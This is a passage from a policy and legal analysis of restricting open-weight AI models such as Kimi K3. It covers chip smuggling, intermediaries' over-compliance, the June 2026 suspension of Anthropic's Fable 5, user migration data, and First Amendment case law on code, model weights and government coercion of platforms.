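Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres after losing the right to buy the chips, so their overseas renting is a good example of displacement. They may now turn to Chinese-made chips or smuggled ones. Huawei and Cambricon make AI chips in China, but Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two of their current products at 55% to 75% below the H100's. Gomes cites a Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Commerce Department plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and has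 threatened them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open-weight models would have the same effect. He expects that if people lose access and have no supervised alternative, some will use AI without their employers' knowledge and others will move to providers outside Western regulation. Countries with little computing power of their own would depend even more on foreign clouds. Officials would see less of what people were doing, and the risk might not fall much.

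His evidence supports this only indirectly. Chip smuggling shows that companies will pay to get around a control on something they badly need. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that their organisation's staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Most of those employees only had to open a website, whereas running K3 despite an order to the clouds would mean finding a server. Neither example concerns a ban on an open model or can show how many users would give up, as most Tornado Cash users did.

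The argument is strongest for people who want K3 and have a supplier outside American control. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 30 countries hosted public clouds with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 such cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. If American clouds refused to run K3, a company in Jakarta could buy access from Alibaba Cloud, which already sells it. The US government would then lose any information it might have got from an American provider's records.

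The November rule makes that move somewhat harder, because Alibaba will now struggle to get Nvidia chips for its foreign data centres. But one company's use of K3 is small enough to fit into whatever capacity remains, and Alibaba can also serve customers from China.

Cloud providers already saw little of the use of models that run at home, because many people who run a 30-billion-weight model on a gaming graphics card never rented a cloud machine. A rule that drove those who do rent off the cloud would make them harder to monitor without making the model much harder to use.

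Gomes would rather leave the weights open and rely on attestation and other hardware safeguards to monitor how people use them. If a government does restrict access, he expects monitored clouds with subsidised access to keep more activity auditable, though he concedes that people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Subsidies would probably attract universities and small firms in countries that lack chips. But they would cost public money, and the users who most need monitoring would have the least reason to accept them.

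## Over-compliance and chilling effects

A cloud cannot easily tell Kimi K3 from another model of the same size, nor can a hub easily tell a derivative of a banned model from an unrelated one. If the law punishes them for hosting a banned model but not for refusing a lawful one, they will tend to refuse whenever they are unsure.

An intermediary over-complies when, to be safe, it refuses more than the law requires. In 2022, for example, GitHub took down Tornado Cash's source code, although the sanctions forbade dealings with the service, not reading its code. An intermediary over-blocks when it cuts off lawful users because it can't tell them from the users it must refuse. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for its American customers because it couldn't identify the foreign ones. A chilling effect can occur without any refusal, as when a programmer gives up lawful work on privacy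 software for fear of prosecution.

### What a doubtful file is worth to its host

Suppose a hub earns $15 a year from hosting one model file. A company that breaks American sanctions or export controls can owe a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. Keeping the file makes financial sense only if the yearly chance of a penalty is below 15 in 375,000, or 1 in 25,000. The hub won't ask a lawyer about the file, because an hour of advice at $400 would cost more than the file earns in 25 years.

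Suppose the hub has 1,000 doubtful files, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the law. If it keeps them all, it earns $15,000 and can expect ten violations, with penalties of up to $3.75 million. If it removes them all, it loses that income and 990 lawful files disappear. Real enforcement is milder, but even if officials noticed only one violation in ten and charged a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be $37,500, still more than the files earn. The people who use the 990 lawful files might value them at far more than $15 each, but that value doesn't appear in the hub's accounts.

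An inference provider that earns $1 million a year from K3 can pay for a legal opinion, apply for a licence or join a lawsuit. Selling the model also increases its legal risk, because each sale may count as a separate violation, and a large cloud could lose government contracts too. Still, hosts would probably over-comply most on free files from obscure publishers and least on popular models they sell. The firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks fit this pattern. They earned fees on Tornado Cash transactions, and most kept including them for a year while the law was unclear.

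Under a ban on Alibaba's Qwen models and their derivatives, Hugging Face could easily find the 170,000 or so that declare their origin. But a test for undeclared derivatives that wrongly flagged about 1% of unrelated models would flag nearly 30,000 of them. A hub that feared penalties would remove these without much inquiry, so about one in seven removals would be a mistake, not counting any genuine undeclared derivatives the test found.

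### Copyright complaints

Researchers have studied this behaviour most closely in copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American host avoids liability for what its users post if, among other things, it removes material promptly when a copyright owner complains. If the host ignores a valid complaint, a court can award the owner up to $150,000 per work in the worst cases.

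In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search. In 4.2%, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4% were doubtful for other reasons, such as not identifying the material clearly or targeting a use that might have been lawful. Some of these doubtful requests may still have been valid, and the figures cover requests, not removals. But some hosts told the researchers that they removed material even when unsure about a complaint, because they feared liability.

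In an older and much smaller test, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom examined hosts' decisions directly. In 2004 it posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on websites at ten Dutch internet providers. It then complained to the providers in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights, and seven of them removed the text. Anyone could have found out that Multatuli died in 1887, but each provider would have had to spend time checking the claim for a customer who paid a few euros a month.

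### GitHub and the Tornado Cash code

The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, imposed on 8 August 2022, barred Americans from transactions with the service or involving its property, according to the law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). Although publishing source code is not a payment, GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its main developers' accounts, which also took down their other contributions.

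GitHub's lawyers had some reason to be nervous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, pointed out that "Tornado Cash" could mean the open-source project, the program running on Ethereum, the website or the people involved. The Treasury had not named any of those people, and EFF could not tell which meaning the Treasury intended. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned organisation, and hosting a project's official page might count as a service. Suspending the accounts is therefore easier to justify under the order than deleting the code.

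Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, used the code to teach his students about privacy technology. After it vanished, he posted his own copy on GitHub, with EFF representing him. GitHub seems to have left the copy up. If so, GitHub was more worried about dealing with a listed project than about the code. EFF wrote to the Treasury about Green's case and got no substantive reply. But in a general answer published on 13 September, the Treasury said Americans could copy the code, put it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, as long as they did not make a prohibited transaction.

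GitHub restored the project on 22 September, nine days after that answer and 45 days after the listing. The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tornado Cash Code Restored on GitHub After US Treasury Clarifies Stance* (2022) both report that people could open and read the files but not change them. The timing is good evidence that GitHub had removed the project out of legal caution, because the code had not changed.

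In a later review of the episode, EFF (2023) noted that the Treasury's answer did not address developing the code further or reusing it in another project, and that it applied only "absent additional facts", a phrase that gave programmers little certainty. In another article, EFF wrote that the takedown had essentially halted further work on the project. Readers could still find the code in Green's copy and other archives, but the people who maintained it lost their accounts and their place to work.

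The same logic would apply to a model hub after an order against Moonshot. Hugging Face might decide that hosting K3's official page was a service to Moonshot and remove it, even if the order contained nothing about downloads. If a researcher then reposted the weights, the hub's response would indicate whether it objected to the files or to its relationship with Moonshot.

### Sanctions by place and employer

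In July 2019 GitHub restricted users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria because of US sanctions. They lost access to private repositories and paid services but could still use public repositories. Some complained that they had no chance to save their private work first. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company was doing no more than the law required. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a Treasury licence to offer its full service in Iran again.

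That case is hard to classify. American law did restrict commercial services to these places, so much of what GitHub did was probably required. But a company that judges location from network addresses will also restrict people who are only visiting. The workplace chat company Slack made this mistake in December 2018, when it closed the accounts of people who had visited a sanctioned country, including some who lived in Canada or the United States. It apologised and restored most of the accounts.

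A similar dispute arose in October 2024 over Linux, the open-source operating system. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed about a dozen Russians from the official list of maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the code. He cited unspecified compliance requirements and wrote that they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Several days later another senior developer, James Bottomley, explained that the rule concerned people whose employers, or their employers' parent companies, were on American sanctions lists.

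This rule was much narrower than the first message had suggested, and a dozen names are a tiny part of a list of well over a thousand. The project also kept the code these people had written. But each volunteer had to prove that the rule didn't apply to them, and at first nobody had told them what the rule was. A hub that demanded proof of origin from publishers of suspected Chinese derivatives would put hobbyists in the same position, and many would probably let their models be taken down.

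### The order of 12 June 2026

On a Friday evening, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only selected partners could use Mythos. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws.

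赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. It required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreigner access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute, and the answers stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later.

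The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking network addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order covered a French engineer in Seattle as well as one in Lyon. If Anthropic had had 100,000 foreign customers, a quick check that wrongly let through 1% of them would have led to 1,000 violations, with possible penalties of around $375 million. Given that risk and one evening's notice, a complete shutdown was the company's only safe choice.

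GitHub could have legally left the Tornado Cash code online, but Anthropic could hardly have served Americans that night and been sure of obeying the order. With more time, Anthropic could have separated some of its customers from the rest. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of individually identifiable American organisations. Fable 5 had far more customers, and Anthropic did not restore their access until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls and 19 days after the shutdown.

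Anthropic argues that the order prevented very little harm. In its tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that the report behind the order said Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an interest in showing this. The government has not published its evidence, and the two sides' accounts of the bypass differ, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

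The settlement itself led to some over-blocking. Anthropic added a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Such filters hurt security teams the most, as Hugging Face found after its break-in in July.

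OpenAI came under similar pressure without a public order. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Deutsche Welle, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the government for choosing who got access, but the company complied, according to the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026).

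### Where Anthropic's users went

Most users who lost Fable 5 seem to have switched to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can record which model helped with each pull request (a proposed change to a software project). In the three days when Fable 5 was on sale before the suspension, 82.3% of these programmers' pull requests listed it. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9% listed Fable 5.

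That last figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the users had lost faith in the model, because after 7 July subscribers had to pay extra to use it and the new classifier made it less convenient for coding. Hua identified models from Anthropic's labels, so the percentages don't measure work that the programmers moved to a Chinese or OpenAI model.

The programmers kept up their output, each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, including those made without Claude. Hua also found that the share of pull requests that projects accepted within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher, so there may have been no difference. This is a weak test of what users lost, because the person who opened a pull request also approved it in 95% of the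 sample, and more than nine in ten of the programmers' requests were already being accepted. An average over thousands of routine changes would also not show the loss to a programmer who needed Fable 5 for one unusually hard job.

The wider market data come from the routing service OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* grouped OpenRouter's June traffic by developer. The last column below adds up the figures for the five Chinese developers in that paper's table: Zhipu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

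| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Zhipu (GLM models) | Five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, release and shutdown | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22, GLM 5.2 appears | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The post's figures fit another explanation at least as well as its conclusion that Zhipu took most of Anthropic's lost share. The five Chinese developers together held about two-thirds of the traffic throughout, so Zhipu probably gained largely from its Chinese rivals, with a strong new model that appeared in the same week. Zhipu's starting share can't have been zero, because the post also reports about 63 billion tokens a day for the older GLM 5.1, or nearly 2% of the total. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% from its peak, to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, but was still roughly a fifth higher than before Fable 5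 came out.

The move to Chinese models had started months earlier. American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). In the week of the order, the four most-used models on the service already came from Chinese companies, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* puts their traffic at 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the figure a month earlier. An OpenRouter report quoted in the article attributes the increase to low prices, although the headline implies that the restrictions caused it.

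The longer-term damage may have been to trust. Zhipu advertised GLM 5.2 as a model that no government could withdraw, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American AI was a risk. It describes Zhipu's release as a response to the order, but a company can't train a model of that size overnight, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and advertising. The argument about trust is plausible, but a month of OpenRouter traffic would not show a foreign ministry's decision in June to build on open weights.

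Hua's results suggest that customers who lose a model usually switch to the most convenient substitute and keep working. If K3 were restricted, an American company whose provider dropped it might pick another model in the same catalogue. The comparison is limited because Fable 5 disappeared everywhere at once, whereas K3 customers could look for another of the model's sixteen or so providers. They would also lose K3's low price if they moved to a closed American model.

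### People who hold back

Chilling effects are harder to measure than removals because a person who decides not to do something leaves no record. In one of the better studies, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the American government monitored the internet. Monthly views of these articles, all of which were legal to read, had risen to about 3.0 million and then fell to about 2.2 million within two months.

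The readers Penney studied feared being watched, and many were not American, so we can't use the study to estimate how many programmers would abandon an open model that the government might ban. It does show that people will give up a lawful activity even when nobody has threatened to punish them for it. Programmers faced a more concrete threat after the Tornado Cash sanctions, when Dutch police arrested one of the project's developers within days. Greer and Holland (2022) argued in *Tornado Cash Sanctions Are Unduly ‘Creative’ With the First Amendment* that the effects threatened open-source software in general. There is no good count of developers who gave up such work, but the fear did not stop everyone, since the rival privacy program Railgun grew quickly in the following years.

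In *Did the US Treasury censor code or illegal actions?*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considered it reasonable for the Treasury to act against a service that criminals were using. It shared EFF's concerns only if the sanctions also covered the source code. The Treasury clarified on 13 September that publishing the code was allowed.

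Companies can also become too cautious, partly because of their own lawyers' advice. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to find every internal tool that might call the two models and consider disabling or rerouting it. It also suggested checking which foreign employees had access and reviewing their obligations before switching to another model, though the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Some of this was sensible for a company whose software had just stopped working. But a company that follows all of it may decide that a new model from any developer is not worth the trouble.

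### Chinese models after the threats of July 2026

Officials spent the summer of 2026 threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions and listings. A source close to the administration told Axios that the approaches under discussion would have a chilling effect on Chinese open models and the American companies that rely on them, without an outright ban. If so, some clouds, hubs or large customers probably dropped the models while it was still legal to use them.

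The public evidence mostly suggests that American companies have not avoided Chinese models out of caution. In August Snowflake, an American data company, added models from DeepSeek and Zhipu to its platform and let customers route tasks to them automatically when they were cheapest or performed best. Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) reports this and Harvey's announcement of a model built partly on K3. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for more than a year by then, so Snowflake's lawyers must have judged that running its published weights was lawful. In November the administration was still considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models, which suggests officials believed that companies were still using them.

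Spending data are less useful here. Fortune (2026) reported that among AI-buying businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for model-serving platforms, which offer open and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The figures ended just as the threats began, and the platforms also sell non-Chinese models.

No prominent American cloud, hub or customer appears to have announced that it was withdrawing Chinese models because of the threats alone. This lack of announcements is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because a company that quietly removes a model, or never approves it, has no reason to say so. Outsiders can also mistake a technical gap in a catalogue for political caution. In August, Amazon's managed service lacked the newest Chinese models, apparently for technical reasons.

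The lack of visible withdrawals roughly fits the arithmetic above. Companies make or save substantial money with these models, and they can afford lawyers who tell them that no rule forbids using the models. A formal listing of Moonshot or a supply-chain rule would change that advice. Nobody pays for a legal opinion on free derivatives on a hub, so these are more likely to disappear first if a threat becomes serious.

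### Clear rules, safe harbours and sensible refusals

Some supporters of control would see companies' caution as a benefit. If the aim is to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, every company that avoids K3 without an order saves the government from having to write and defend one. Whether officials may lawfully rely on threats in this way is a separate question. The policy's weakness is that the government can't choose what companies avoid. They will drop whatever is easiest to drop, which may be a student's retrained Qwen model rather than the service the government was worried about. GitHub removed the Tornado Cash code, and five weeks later the Treasury said it had not wanted that.

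When officials do want to avoid over-compliance, clarifying a rule can help quickly. GitHub restored the Tornado Cash code nine days after the Treasury posted a short clarification on its website. A rule on models could list the fingerprints of the banned files and state whether it covers derivatives, fine-tuned versions and research copies. In the earlier example, the hub would then know that most of its 1,000 doubtful files were lawful, and the $15 it earned on each would be enough reason to keep them.

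A safe harbour, a promise that the law won't punish a company that meets certain conditions, can reduce over-compliance or encourage it. Copyright law protects a host that removes material after a complaint, which makes removal the safe choice even when the complaint is doubtful. A safe harbour for model hubs could instead protect them until, say, three days after a government notice named a specific file, so they would have no reason to remove anything sooner. But the government would have to find the derivatives itself, and because new Qwen derivatives appear every day, it would always be behind. It would have to choose between missing some derivatives and having hubs take down unrelated models.

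When a rule restricts who may use a model, advance notice matters as much as clarity. Anthropic understood the June order well enough, but had no time to build the checks that would have let it keep serving Americans. A week's warning might have let some of them keep their access, but it would also have left the supposed danger in place a week longer.

Some refusals come from concerns other than legal fear. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because their data might end up in China and the answers might contain propaganda. Microsoft was also selling DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, where customers' data did not go to DeepSeek. It refused only the product that posed the particular risk it had identified. A hospital might likewise decline to put an untested model in charge of prescriptions,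 whichever country the model came from.

One way to tell such decisions from over-compliance is to ask whether the company would change its mind if the legal threat went away. GitHub did so within nine days. Microsoft would presumably still object to the app whatever the Treasury promised. A bank that rejects K3 after its own security tests has made a business decision, but one that rejects it because of Congress's letters to Airbnb may well change its mind once the letters stop.

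## Legal limits on ordering or pressing an intermediary

An American official who wants Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3 can order the company to do so or threaten it until it does. Either could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but only if publishing a model's weights counts as speech. No American court appears to have ruled on that. Judges would probably start with three older cases about computer code, two of them from the 1990s dispute over encryption exports.

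### Computer code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a government licence to share it. The State Department refused him one, even for the academic paper describing the program, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text programmers write and read, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel therefore found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a demand that people get permission before they speak, which courts rarely allow. It gave no opinion on object code, the machine instructions a computer produces from the source.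 The ruling has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, which export rules restricted. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government can still regulate code based on what it does. Such a rule must pass intermediate scrutiny: it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

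*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, which the magazine publisher Eric Corley had posted as both source and object code. The Second Circuit presumed that both were speech, since a programmer can learn from either, but it upheld an order to take them down because the order concerned the program's ability to unlock discs. The order also barred Corley from knowingly linking to copies on other sites. On that reasoning, a valid order against K3 could forbid an American website to link to the files on ModelScope.

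The Third Circuit gave code less protection in February 2026. New Jersey makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only if the person claiming its protection shows that the particular use communicates ideas. It rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because code can carry out a task without expressing anything. Courts must consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and the code's purpose. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add those details.

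The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) describes a disagreement over when judges should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, they accept that code is speech, then consider its function when weighing the restriction. In the Third Circuit, code's function can mean that the First Amendment doesn't apply at all. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the justices asked it to, which usually means that at least one of them is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026). If the Court takes the case, its ruling in this dispute over printed guns could settle much of the law on model weights.

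### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that publishing weights is generally not speech. He argues that a skilled engineer can read source code but learns nothing from looking at weights, which are billions of numbers that serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He accepts that people can learn from weights by running or analysing them, but he doesn't think this is enough to make publishing them speech. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that sharing weights is conduct.

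Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them as text and discuss them. If they are right, the government would have more trouble ordering GitHub to remove the source code of vLLM, software that runs K3, than ordering Hugging Face to remove K3.

The opposing argument is that researchers take models apart to learn how they work, and publish altered weights so that others can check their results. *Corley* is the most helpful precedent for this argument, because the court required only that the code could convey information to a trained person, not that it be easy to read. Even under the Third Circuit's test, a scientist who posts a modified Qwen model alongside a paper could probably show that the files help communicate a finding. Somebody who posts a compressed copy so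 that it fits on a gaming card would have a much harder time showing this. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, cited *Junger* when it warned that a bill on AI export controls might raise First Amendment problems, but the passage it relied on is about source code.

Users may have a better claim than publishers. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code isn't speech, because players have a right to the game. A restriction on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who use the model to write or to get information. That depends partly on whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, and criticizes an early ruling by a judge who doubted it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, but not the model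 itself as a speaker.

Rozenshtein replies that most people don't need the weights, because they use closed models or reach a model through a cloud. This argument can defend an order that covers only hubs, but not one that also covers inference providers, because American users who didn't already have the files would then have no lawful way to use K3. The government would instead have to argue that those users can say the same things with another model.

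K3's Chinese origin does not remove the speech claim. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A ban based on a model's loyalty to Beijing's version of history, one of the things *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes to test, would therefore be the easiest kind to attack, and much harder to defend than a ban based on the model's skill at breaking into computers.

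### The TikTok ruling

In 2024 Congress forbade American app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok had 170 million American users, so a company that ignored the law could in theory have owed $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). It assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that the government had good reason to stop China from collecting data on so many Americans.

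The TikTok ruling is the best precedent for a rule on intermediaries, because the Court accepted foreign control as a reason and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow. The reason they accepted applies to Moonshot's own app, but not to K3 when Fireworks runs it on American machines and nothing goes to China. The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what TikTok's users saw, and the Court did not rely on that argument. A ban on K3 because of possible hidden weaknesses would need its own evidence.

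Apple and Google gave the law banning TikTok more weight than the president's promises. They removed the app from their stores in January 2025 and kept it out for weeks after President Trump ordered officials not to enforce the ban. They restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may criticise, warn or try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten to punish it for carrying someone else's speech. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent a distributor lists of titles it found objectionable for young people and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the titles. The distributor withdrew the books, and the Court held that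 the scheme was unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court updated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and power, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

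Most of the known pressure over Chinese models would probably pass this test. The September security advisory gave information and threatened nobody. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, not the American companies that host their models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the disclosure plan is meant to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without new restrictions, but courts generally let the government require a business to state plain facts about its products. A private call to Microsoft about Chinese models would be different if the official calling also decided on Microsoft's contracts and linked the two. Even then, a court that agreed with Rozenshtein about weights might find that the official had suppressed no speech.

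### Who can sue

A hub that gets such a call can take the government to court. If it complies instead, its users have few options. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, and Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what they choose to remove. A user can still sue the officials, but has to prove that the officials caused the removal.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials, since the platforms had their own policies and reasons to enforce them. Hugging Face's rules also give it many independent grounds for removing a model, so a user suing over a removal could face the same problem.

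In *Bantam Books*, by contrast, the Court let the publishers sue although the commission had written only to the Rhode Island distributor, partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court. A hub has even less reason to fight over a free file. Unlike in *Murthy*, it was clear why the distributor had stopped selling the books.

In a 2026 case, officials left equally clear evidence of coercion. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group about the operations of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and the Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app about the same operations. According to the *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem used the threat of criminal law to make Facebook disable the group and Apple remove the app. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) contrasts the case with *Murthy*, where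 the evidence of coercion was thin, because the officials in this case had boasted about their demands on television. In the spring, Jorge Alonso, a federal judge in Chicago, found that the plaintiffs were likely to win because of the officials' "thinly veiled threats". He barred further coercion and ordered the government to notify Apple and Facebook's owner, Meta, of his ruling.

The order did not restore the app or the group, because Apple and Facebook were not defendants. The companies could decide whether to bring them back, The Indiana Lawyer reported. Goldman (2026) argues in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that the government had in effect already won by keeping both out of use for many months. The government settled the case over the app in November, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to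 pull ICE tracking app* (2026). Damages are unlikely to deter officials either. The Supreme Court has all but ruled out damages against federal officials for violating free speech, and in 2025 an appeals court protected Vullo, a state official, from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

For K3, the strongest plaintiff would probably be an American who had published a derivative and lost it, since that person could claim a right to publish as well as a right to read. People cut off by a formal order also find it easier to show what caused their loss. After the June order against Anthropic, a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, asked a court to cancel it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.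 The department's earlier view that remote access was not an export supported this argument, as did a pending bill in Congress to give the department authority over remote access. But the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual law for challenging agencies, so Legion had to meet a harder standard than someone suing over a pollution rule, for example. The government lifted the order on 30 June, which may have left the court little to decide.

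### The exemption for informational materials

The president also needs a statute. Treasury sanctions and the supply-chain powers both come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings in foreign property during a declared emergency. A House bill described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would have officials consider using the same act against companies that copy American models.

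Congress limited the act in 1988 and again in 1994. The president may not use it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The law lists publications, films, photographs, compact discs and artworks as examples. It lets the government keep some export controls, but that exception does not cover imports.

Courts applied the limit to intermediaries in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to use the 1977 act to stop American app stores from offering TikTok and American companies from hosting it. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because they indirectly regulated the videos and other material that users exchanged with people abroad. TikTok later lost its challenge to a 2024 law, but that does not undo those rulings, because the law was separate from the 1977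 act and the exemption did not apply to it.

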